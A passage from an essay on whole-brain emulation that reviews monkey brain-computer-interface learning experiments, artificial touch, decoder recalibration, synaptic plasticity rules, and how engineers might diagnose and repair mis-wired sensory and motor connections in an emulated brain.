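Each day, the monkeys used a normal decoder for 250 to 400 trials before the researchers switched to a scrambled one without warning. The monkeys then had another 400 to 600 trials to learn it. They regained good control when the patterns had been shuffled, but improved little or not at all when the signals had been shuffled. After learning shuffled patterns, they briefly performed worse on returning to the normal decoder, a typical sign of adaptation that did not appear after shuffled signals.

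The two kinds of change hurt performance equally at first, and both required similar changes in the neurons' preferred directions. For one monkey, the researchers also moved signals in groups, so that both kinds of change had $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible arrangements. Correcting either kind of error therefore took the same 22 bits, but the monkey could still learn only one kind easily.

The shuffled signals were also a fairly mild test. Sadtler and colleagues chose only changes they expected to be neither too easy nor too hard, and these typically sent the cursor 20 to 45 degrees off course at first. A completely random arrangement could be much worse.

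### Old patterns for new movements

Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, examined how monkeys learn shuffled patterns so quickly. They analysed 48 sessions with three monkeys. One session went like this:

| Stage | Targets reached | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Normal decoder | 100% | 0.88 s |
| First 50 trials after the change | 18% | 3.73 s |
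| Best 50 trials after practice | 100% | 1.88 s |

The monkey had learned to hit every target again but took twice as long. Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys were using almost the same set of activity patterns as before, but had linked them to different movements. A pattern that used to move the cursor left might now move it up. The movements were slower because some patterns that would have moved the cursor quickly under the new decoder were not in the old set. Most of the improvement came from better aim, and hardly any came from faster movement.

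Patients with a nerve transfer do something similar when they first bend the elbow by trying to move the wrist. Sakellaridi and colleagues found the same strategy in a paralysed man who controlled a cursor with neurons in his parietal cortex. He could cope with a scrambled decoder if he could compensate by aiming at a different place, but otherwise he failed to adapt. They could not rule out that he needed more time.

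When only four neurons control a cursor, the motor cortex can retune those particular cells. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, each of four recorded units pushed a cursor in one direction, which the researchers assigned without regard to what the unit did during normal movement. Across eight assignments in two monkeys, the units' preferred directions shifted on average towards the assigned ones, and their firing varied more strongly. Simple re-aiming would have rotated the preferred directions of most units together, but the other recorded neurons showed such a rotation in only one of the eight cases. Retuning 90 particular cells at once seems much harder, because a missed target doesn't show which cells caused the error.

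### New patterns over several days

The monkey that mastered a shuffled decoder practised for days, while Sadtler's monkeys had only hours with each change. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues reported that, with several days of practice, monkeys could also learn the harder kind of change, in which the signals must vary together in new ways. New activity patterns emerged as the monkeys improved. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, the researchers established a causal link between these patterns and the new abilities. They could do this because they knew the decoder and could calculate how each pattern would move the cursor.

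The limit on what the cortex can learn within hours is therefore not permanent. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* offers one explanation of why new patterns take longer to learn. It describes a simulated network whose connections change in response to an error signal that the network also has to learn. The simulation reproduced the difference between the two kinds of change. On this account, the neurons can produce new patterns, but the brain first has to discover which changes in their activity would reduce the error.

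This matters for an emulation, because its builders could let it practise for as long as necessary. But the monkeys could see the cursor correctly throughout. If an emulation's connections to its eyes and muscles were both scrambled, it would have no reliable way to see its mistakes.

### Artificial touch

Interfaces can also send signals into the brain by stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch. In 1998 Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. They then replaced the second vibration with electrical pulses in the fingertip's area of the cortex, and the monkeys did the task almost as well.

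In 2016 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported stimulating the brain's hand area in a man paralysed by a spinal injury. He felt the pulses on his own palm and fingers, in places that matched the brain's map and stayed much the same for six months. The group later connected the electrodes to touch sensors on a robotic hand that he controlled with his motor cortex. With touch, his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 20 seconds to 10.

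More recent experiments use several electrodes at once. In 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues produced sensations of edges, and of movement across the skin, in people with paralysis. They first had to map where each person felt each electrode, then choose electrodes whose sensations lined up. In a related study, Charles Greenspon and colleagues found that the location of each electrode's sensation stayed stable in three people throughout.

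In all of these studies, the researchers deliberately matched the sensor to the felt location, so none tested what happens when the two differ. The best test comes from electrodes on nerves in the arm. In 2020 Max Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues reported on three amputees whose artificial hands had a touch sensor in one place but produced a feeling in another. The users could see the mismatch every time they touched something, but after more than a year of daily use, the feeling had not moved towards the sensor.

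People or animals may still be able to learn to use a misplaced signal. In 2015 Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes trained two monkeys to reach for a target they could not see. Eight electrodes in the touch cortex signalled the target's direction and distance from the hand in an arbitrary code. The monkeys first saw moving dots that gave the same information, and gradually learned to reach with the stimulation alone. When both signals were available, the monkeys combined them to reach more accurately.

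A person who felt the thumb's sensor on the ring finger could probably learn what the feeling meant in the same way. But learning an arbitrary code for eight electrodes is a small problem, and nobody has shown that an adult can learn one for thousands. The amputees' experience also suggests that the sensation stays in the wrong place even after a person learns the code, so an emulated person might learn to handle objects well while touch still felt wrong.

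### Adjusting the decoder

Practical interfaces leave most of the adaptation to software. Engineers record neural activity while the user intends a known movement and fit the decoder to those recordings, rather than waiting for the brain to learn an arbitrary mapping.

Fitting a decoder can be very fast. In one of Sadtler and colleagues' methods, one monkey watched a cursor move by itself to each of eight targets ten times. Each movement took about a second, plus half a second of pauses, so the procedure took about two minutes. The recordings were enough to fit a decoder that the monkey could use straight away. For the other monkey, the researchers fitted a rough decoder after 16 such movements and let the monkey take over with help. At first, the software cancelled any motion that was not directly towards the target. It gradually withdrew this help while the researchers refitted the decoder,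 and the monkey had full control after about 80 trials.

Speech takes longer because it involves more movements to tell apart. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with the paralysing disease ALS who had 256 electrodes in his speech cortex. After 30 minutes of recordings, the system recognised his attempts at speech with 99.6% accuracy from a vocabulary of 50 words. The next day, after 1.4 more hours of data, it reached 90.2% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

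Recorded signals drift as electrodes shift or the brain's activity changes, so most systems need regular recalibration. Some can now recalibrate in the background. Chaofei Fan and colleagues reported in 2023 that software could do this for a handwriting interface by correcting the interface's output with a model of English and treating the corrected text as what the user had meant to write. The interface stayed about 94% accurate for over a year without stopping for calibration sessions.

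Other decoders rely on features of brain activity that do not drift. Using electrodes on the surface of the brain, Natraj, Seko and colleagues found in *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold* that the activity patterns for different imagined movements kept very stable positions relative to one another. In 2025 the group reported that a paralysed man had used such an interface to control a robotic arm for seven months with little or no recalibration.

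Too much recalibration can interfere with the brain's learning, though. When Ganguly and Carmena refitted their decoder on new data, it predicted arm movements as well as the old one but gave the neurons slightly different weights. A monkey that had mastered the old decoder immediately performed worse with the new one. When they refitted it every day, performance varied more and the neurons did not settle into a stable pattern. Switching between fixed decoders caused no lasting trouble, and after four days one monkey could use either of two, with success rates of 97.5% and 99%. Cochlear implant users could likewise return to an old frequency map at once. It therefore seems best to make a large correction early and then leave the mapping unchanged long enough for the brain to adapt to the remaining mismatch.

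Adjusting the decoder alone may not fix some errors. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports simulations in which a network only partly recovered from shuffled signals when the decoder could change its weights but could not follow changes in the patterns of joint activity. The researchers propose testing this with real interfaces.

### From ninety signals to a million fibres

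Each human corticospinal tract has a million fibres, roughly 11,000 times the number of signals in Sadtler's experiments. Interface researchers seldom plan for so many connections. Serruya estimates that linking a living brain to an emulation would take at least 500 to 840 neurons, and ideally 500,000. The higher minimum assumes access to 120 areas of the cortex and that seven neurons are enough to get useful information from each. A sample of that size may be enough for a useful implant, but an emulation's builders have to connect every fibre whose function they want to preserve.

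Fitting a decoder should still be possible at that scale. Sadtler and colleagues used about 1,470 samples of 45 milliseconds each, or roughly 16 per signal. At the same ratio, a million fibres would need about eight and a half days of recorded movement in the emulation's own time. Fitting is harder when two fibres nearly always fire together, because the recordings can't show how much each should contribute. The resulting decoder might work well for practised movements and fail on new ones.

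Learning without the engineers' help could become much harder as the number of fibres grows. Suppose the brain's existing patterns occupy $d$ of $N$ possible dimensions. If the mapping is random, existing patterns can drive each output with only about

$$\sqrt{d/N}$$

of the strength they would have if the mapping matched them. For ten dimensions and 90 signals, this is a third, which gives a monkey something to work with. For a million fibres whose activity had 1,000 dimensions, it would be about 3%. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has measured how many dimensions the activity of a whole tract has. But it suggests that the success with 41 shuffled neurons would not carry over to a completely shuffled nerve.

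The monkeys' task was harder in one respect than an emulation's would be. Their motor cortex has many millions of neurons, and the brain had to discover which few dozen affected the cursor. In an emulation, every connected fibre would have some effect, and a large group of fibres could still work if a few were connected in the wrong place.

The experiments also shuffled signals without regard to what the neurons normally do, whereas an emulation's errors would probably mostly swap neighbouring fibres. If neighbouring fibres usually fire together, swapping them does little harm, just as swapping neurons 1 and 3 did nothing in the three-neuron example. Swaps between opposing muscles would do more damage, as they did in the simulated fly legs. Nobody has yet scrambled a decoder with thousands of neurons by mostly swapping neighbours, although the method would be the same.

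## Whether an emulation could repair its own wiring

The monkeys, ferrets and implant users who adapted to wrong signals had living brains, whereas an emulation has only the plasticity its builders give it. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without plasticity would be severely confused and have anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. It might still remember a phone number briefly, since ongoing neural activity may be enough for that, but it could not learn to use a mis-wired hand through practice.

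### A rule for changing synapses

Many proposed rules depend on the order in which two neurons fire. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires shortly after. If $\Delta t$ is the receiving neuron's firing time minus the sending neuron's, one pair of spikes changes the synapse's weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t>0\\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t<0.\end{cases}$$

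*Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on designing brain-like computer chips, sets both $A_+$ and $A_-$ to 0.01 and both time constants to 20 milliseconds, and starts each synapse at a weight of 0.5.

Suppose a touch signal normally reaches a neuron 5 milliseconds before that neuron fires, which strengthens the synapse by 0.0078 each time. If the builders deliver the signal 10 milliseconds late, while other inputs still make the neuron fire on time, the signal arrives 5 milliseconds after the neuron fires and the synapse weakens by 0.0078 instead. A small timing error in the interface could therefore make the emulation unlearn a correct connection.

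The rule also doesn't depend on whether an action succeeded. *Syn2Logic* describes a version in which each pairing leaves a fading trace at the synapse, and the weight changes only when a reward signal arrives. In a brain, dopamine can serve as that signal. But the signals that trigger dopamine release, such as those for pain or a sweet taste, also arrive through the interface, so if those fibres are connected wrongly, the emulation may learn the wrong thing from each attempt.

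Stronger synapses help only if a misplaced fibre already has some route to the right neurons. Otherwise new connections have to grow. Hiratani and Fukai (2016), in *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, note that the adult cortex creates and eliminates a small fraction of its spines every day. Spines are the tiny bumps on a neuron's branches that receive many of its synapses. The branches grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could ignore the birth of new neurons if it only has to run faithfully for a few days. They think the remodelling of branches and synapses, however, is probably important for learning. A repair that takes months would need this remodelling. Zanichelli and colleagues list the growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation.

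### What scans and recordings reveal about learning

A scan captures each synapse at one moment, so it shows the result of past learning much better than the rule that produced it. It can still hold some clues to the rule. When one neuron makes two synapses onto another, both are exposed to much the same spikes, so any similarity in their sizes may reflect that activity. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* applied this idea to a scanned piece of mouse visual cortex measuring 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres. The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is in either a small or a large state, with continuous variation added. The two synapses in a pair were usually in the same state, but their continuous variations were unrelated. A timing rule or something like it could be setting the state, with random fluctuation causing the continuous variation.

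That narrows down the rule but doesn't give its time constants or show which chemicals turn it on. Such searches are also still small. *Evaluating traces of Hebbian plasticity in the Drosophila antennal lobe* (Ferreira Castro, Wilson and Cardona, 2023) was based on 256 synapses from a fly larva.

Recordings of activity leave a different gap, because many plasticity rules can produce the same activity. *Memory by a thousand rules* describes an automated search that found thousands of combinations of rules for connections among excitatory and inhibitory neurons, all of which kept a simulated network stable. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* also found different rules that gave identical network behaviour, and its search began to fail as the rules became more complex. This is a serious problem for repair because two emulations could match a person's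 recorded brain activity equally well and still respond differently to a mis-wired eye, if the recordings don't include the original brain coping with one.

The chemistry is harder still, with about 200 chemical species known to take part in synaptic plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that many of them are redundant and that a few variables per synapse would capture most of its behavior. That may be right for the synapse itself, but the neuromodulators that switch learning on and off come from elsewhere in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and that most brain models leave these signals out.

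### Why a poor model can't learn its way out

*The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) reports that modellers who add learning to the fruit fly's complete wiring map still disagree about what triggers a change in a synapse. Flies learn about smells in the mushroom body, where each odour activates a small share of the neurons called Kenyon cells. Dopamine then weakens the synapses from those cells onto the output neurons. Biologists have studied few learning circuits so thoroughly, yet some models require the neurons on both sides of a synapse to be active together, some require dopamine, and some require a combination of the two.

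Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added a dopamine-based learning rule to the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues, in which synapse strengths had been constant. With the wiring as mapped, the simulated fly could hardly have learned to tell smells apart, because any two odours activated nearly the same relay neurons (an overlap of 0.96, where 1 means identical). Asis traced this to 44 local neurons that communicate partly through electrical junctions, which the model lacks. Reversing the sign of these neurons' output separated the odours but left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active, so Asis also multiplied the strength of the Kenyon cells' input by eight.

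After these corrections the model learned well. Thirty pairings of an odour with simulated punishment cut the response of the "approach" neurons from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to an unpunished odour changed little. But the result was sensitive to the model's settings. When Asis multiplied the input by six instead of eight, learning was about half as strong, and a second odour produced only a quarter of the change. Whether learning the second odour eroded the memory of the first depended on whether the weakest connections were left out. A learning rule that could only weaken synapses got stuck after one round of learning and unlearning, while one that could also strengthen them completed all four rounds.

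Minnick and colleagues simulated the same circuit using a different map. Each of two test odours activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and training on one odour weakened the response to both about equally. Learning became specific to the trained odour only after they reduced the output of one class of neuron to about 15% of its original strength.

In both cases an error in the brain model prevented useful learning, and a person who knew how real flies respond had to find and correct it. An emulation with a similar error in its visual or motor system could practise for years without improving. Plasticity is therefore an unreliable way to repair a rough emulation, because the brain model has to be quite accurate before it can correct mistakes in the interface.

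### Repairs in software

If the model does learn properly, its engineers can repair wiring in ways that a surgeon can't. Correcting a misgrown nerve in a hand means cutting it again and waiting months for it to regrow. In an emulation, the connection is an entry in a list, so engineers could swap two fibres almost instantly. Linssen and Koene expect operators to keep backups, so engineers could also undo a failed change, along with everything the emulation had learned from it.

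Engineers could also switch learning off during tests. The emulation would form no lasting memories, and the false signals would not change its synapses, but it could still report whether a light was on the left or the right. They could read the activity of every simulated neuron, whereas the best electrodes in a patient record from a few hundred.

Copies would let the builders test many mappings at once. This is most useful when the scan has already removed most of the uncertainty, or when engineers have a sensitive test of partial success. Suppose the builders have sorted the hearing fibres into groups but don't know the order of the groups. With 10 groups there are 3.6 million possible orders, and a million copies could try them all in four minutes at one test per minute. With 100 groups there are about $10^{158}$, too many for any number of copies to try. The search then becomes feasible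 only if a partly correct mapping scores better than a wrong one. If the score rises each time one group goes into its proper place, ordering 100 groups takes at most about 5,000 trials.

A good solution has to be found only once for each brain, because every later copy can start from the repaired state and could share whatever the first one learned in months of practice. Much less would carry over to another person, whose optic nerve may have half a million more or fewer fibres, though the methods and the typical codes for each type of fibre would.

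Speed is the advantage that depends most on hardware. Linssen and Koene say an emulation could run at almost any speed, given enough computing power. At a hundred times normal speed, a year of practice would take under four days. The practice would have to happen in a virtual body, because a robot's arm can't fall or swing a hundred times faster.

### Reopening a critical period

Since young brains adapt much better, builders might try to restore this adaptability to an adult emulation's cortex. Biologists have partly done this in animals. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the nets of molecules that form around certain neurons as the cortex matures. When they closed one eye of an adult rat after this treatment, its visual cortex came to respond more to the open eye, as it would in a much younger animal.

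A software version could be as simple as increasing $A_+$ and $A_-$ in one part of the brain. The danger is that learning rules also respond to coincidences. If two neurons each fire five times a second at random, they fire within 20 milliseconds of each other about once a second. Under the rule above, the resulting changes cancel out on average but still add up to a random drift of roughly

$$0.0066\,\sqrt{n}$$

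after $n$ such pairings. The drift exceeds the starting weight of 0.5 after about 5,700 pairings, or an hour and a half. If the builders make learning ten times stronger, it takes about a minute. Real synapses are far more stable than this because other processes hold them in place, and an emulation would need those as well. But anything that loosens the synapses enough to learn a new map also loosens whatever they already store.

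Experiments on mice suggest the same. Nadine Gogolla and colleagues found in 2009 that dissolving the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, let training erase fear memories that would otherwise have lasted. Removing the nets from an emulation's visual cortex might similarly erase its ability to read or to recognise a friend. Builders could limit the change to early sensory areas and save a copy first. But a reopened critical period is useful only if the incoming signals make sense. Hubel and Wiesel's kittens lost the use of an eye because their brains were flexible while that eye was sending no visual information.

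### Months with poor senses

The emulated person may have to spend a long time with bad senses and a clumsy body. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that deprivation causes mental deficits within days, citing a 1966 paper by John Zubek and M. MacNeill about volunteers who had to lie still. Some of the effects that researchers reported in that period probably came from participants' expectations. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in an ordinary room for a few hours and gave some of them a panic button and a release form to sign. Those people showed more of the typical symptoms of deprivation than the others.

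Later work suggests that losing input affects people, but that they can live with losing a great deal of it. When Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded 13 sighted volunteers for five days, 10 had visual hallucinations. In a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but can see and hear, 47 of 65 described themselves as happy. Those who answered may have been better off than those who didn't, but the survey still suggests that paralysis alone needn't be unbearable if someone can perceive the world and communicate.

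A scrambled emulation could be worse off than either group, because its senses would deliver a constant stream of meaningless signals. No experiment on humans has closely reproduced this condition. The obvious precaution is to leave each nerve silent until its mapping is roughly right, starting with the sense that is easiest to check. Engineers can also pause the emulation while they work so that it doesn't experience the wait, although it gets no practice while paused.

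Mass testing on copies multiplies the same concern. If each copy is a person, 5,000 trials would mean confusing a person 5,000 times, and restoring a backup discards whatever the copy went through. Linssen and Koene point out that there is no consensus on what would give an upload moral status.

A year of relearning how to see and move would also affect the person the scan was meant to preserve, because it would change a great many synapses, some of which also store old skills. This is probably tolerable if the memories survive, as it is for people who relearn movement after a spinal injury, and the original scan would still be on file. But it gives builders a reason to correct the list of connections wherever they can, so that the brain has as few errors as possible to adapt to.

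### Telling a wiring fault from a model fault

All of these repairs assume that the engineers know the interface is at fault. Suppose an emulated person can't recognise a cup. The fibres from the eye may be in the wrong order, or the model of the visual cortex may be bad. Behaviour alone can't always separate the two. If $P$ is the arrangement of the incoming fibres, $F$ is everything the brain model does with them, and $Q$ is any reshuffling, then

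$$F\,P\,s=(F\,Q^{-1})(Q\,P)\,s$$

for every signal $s$. A correct brain with a correct interface behaves exactly like a brain with scrambled inputs and an interface scrambled the opposite way. The second system would pass every behavioural test until somebody corrected one of its two errors.

Linssen and Koene propose two batteries of tests for judging an emulation. One examines the network's activity, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how closely different neurons keep time. The other uses standard psychological tests. In the N-back task, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. Other tests involve putting pegs in a board, or copying a complicated figure from memory. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient, and do not design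 it to locate a fault in the interface. With some additions it could help to do so:

| Test | If the interface is wrong | If the brain model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep-like activity with no input | Probably normal | Often abnormal |
| The same N-back task by sight and by hearing | Fails in the mis-wired sense | Fails in both, if the fault is in memory |
| Stimulating the visual cortex directly, bypassing the eye | Ordered patches of light | Distorted or missing responses |
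| Running the model with shorter time steps | No improvement | Improves, if long steps caused the fault |
| Moving a block of fibres | The errors move too | The errors mostly stay |

The time-step test is based on a known problem in which simulated neurons start to fire in unison if the simulation's time steps are too long. This false rhythm fades as the steps get shorter.

None of these tests is decisive on its own. A fault in the model of the visual cortex affects only one sense, just as a bad optic nerve would. The steering neuron DNa02 turned the simulated fly the wrong way because the model lacked background activity, and swapping left with right would only have hidden that fault. The merged odours in Asis's model would also have looked like a fault in the nose.

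The best reference for judging an emulation would be the original person. Linssen and Koene stress that the aim is to match that person's results, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should still have trouble reading. This requires testing people thoroughly before the scan, and ideally recording how their neurons respond to known pictures and sounds. They also suggest testing the emulation immediately after the upload, before a new way of life changes the person's character and goals. Immediate testing works well for memories and network activity. For eyesight or dexterity, it would mostly measure how much the emulation still had to adapt, so those tests would have to be repeated over months.

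Engineers can also practise on artificial cases. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest growing an artificial network on a computer, making virtual slices of it, and checking whether the reconstruction software recovers the known wiring. Interfaces could be tested in a similar way, with one team planting errors in the connections, the neuron models or both, and another trying to find them. A diagnostic method that fails on a simulated fly is unlikely to be safe to use on a person.

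### Whether anyone has to understand the brain

Diagnosis bears on an old dispute about whether builders of an emulation must understand the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom, like Hanson, hold that they need only good models of its components. Hanson further supports this view in *The Age of Em*, arguing that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry those signals should be largely isolated from everything else in the cell.

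Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues the opposite in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. One example is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in bursts when a baby suckles. Biologists knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, but it still took decades to build a model that reproduced the bursts. The cells coordinate by releasing chemicals from the branches that normally receive signals. Another example is the aversion people develop to a food that made them sick hours after they ate it. The molecular changes behind it seem to start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and some last eight hours. A test of how such a neuron responds to the last few seconds of input would not detect them. Some receptors can also alter a neuron's rules of plasticity.

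Byrnes's main point is about debugging. He writes that until a simulation reproduces the right behaviour, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it." He would first map a human brain and work out what its circuits do, then measure whatever the map had missed.

Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute express related doubts in the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Davy Deng thinks the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* needs to be supplemented with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from the whole animal. Ila Fiete is encouraged by models that combine wiring with existing knowledge of a circuit to infer what single neurons do. She thinks the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

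A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes avoiding the problem by filming and recording a mouse in great detail, then training an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. The network would learn its connections to the body during training, so it would have no severed fibres to match. But by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it would be closer to a simulation than an emulation, and a human version would face the same difficulty as the language model trained on a diary.

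The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to choose the right data and test the result. If every component were right from the start, Hanson's argument would hold and nobody would need to know how the brain worked. But Byrnes has the stronger case on repair. Modellers could correct the fly's sense of smell because biologists had already measured how many Kenyon cells respond to an odour. Nobody has a comparable number to check against for most of the human brain.
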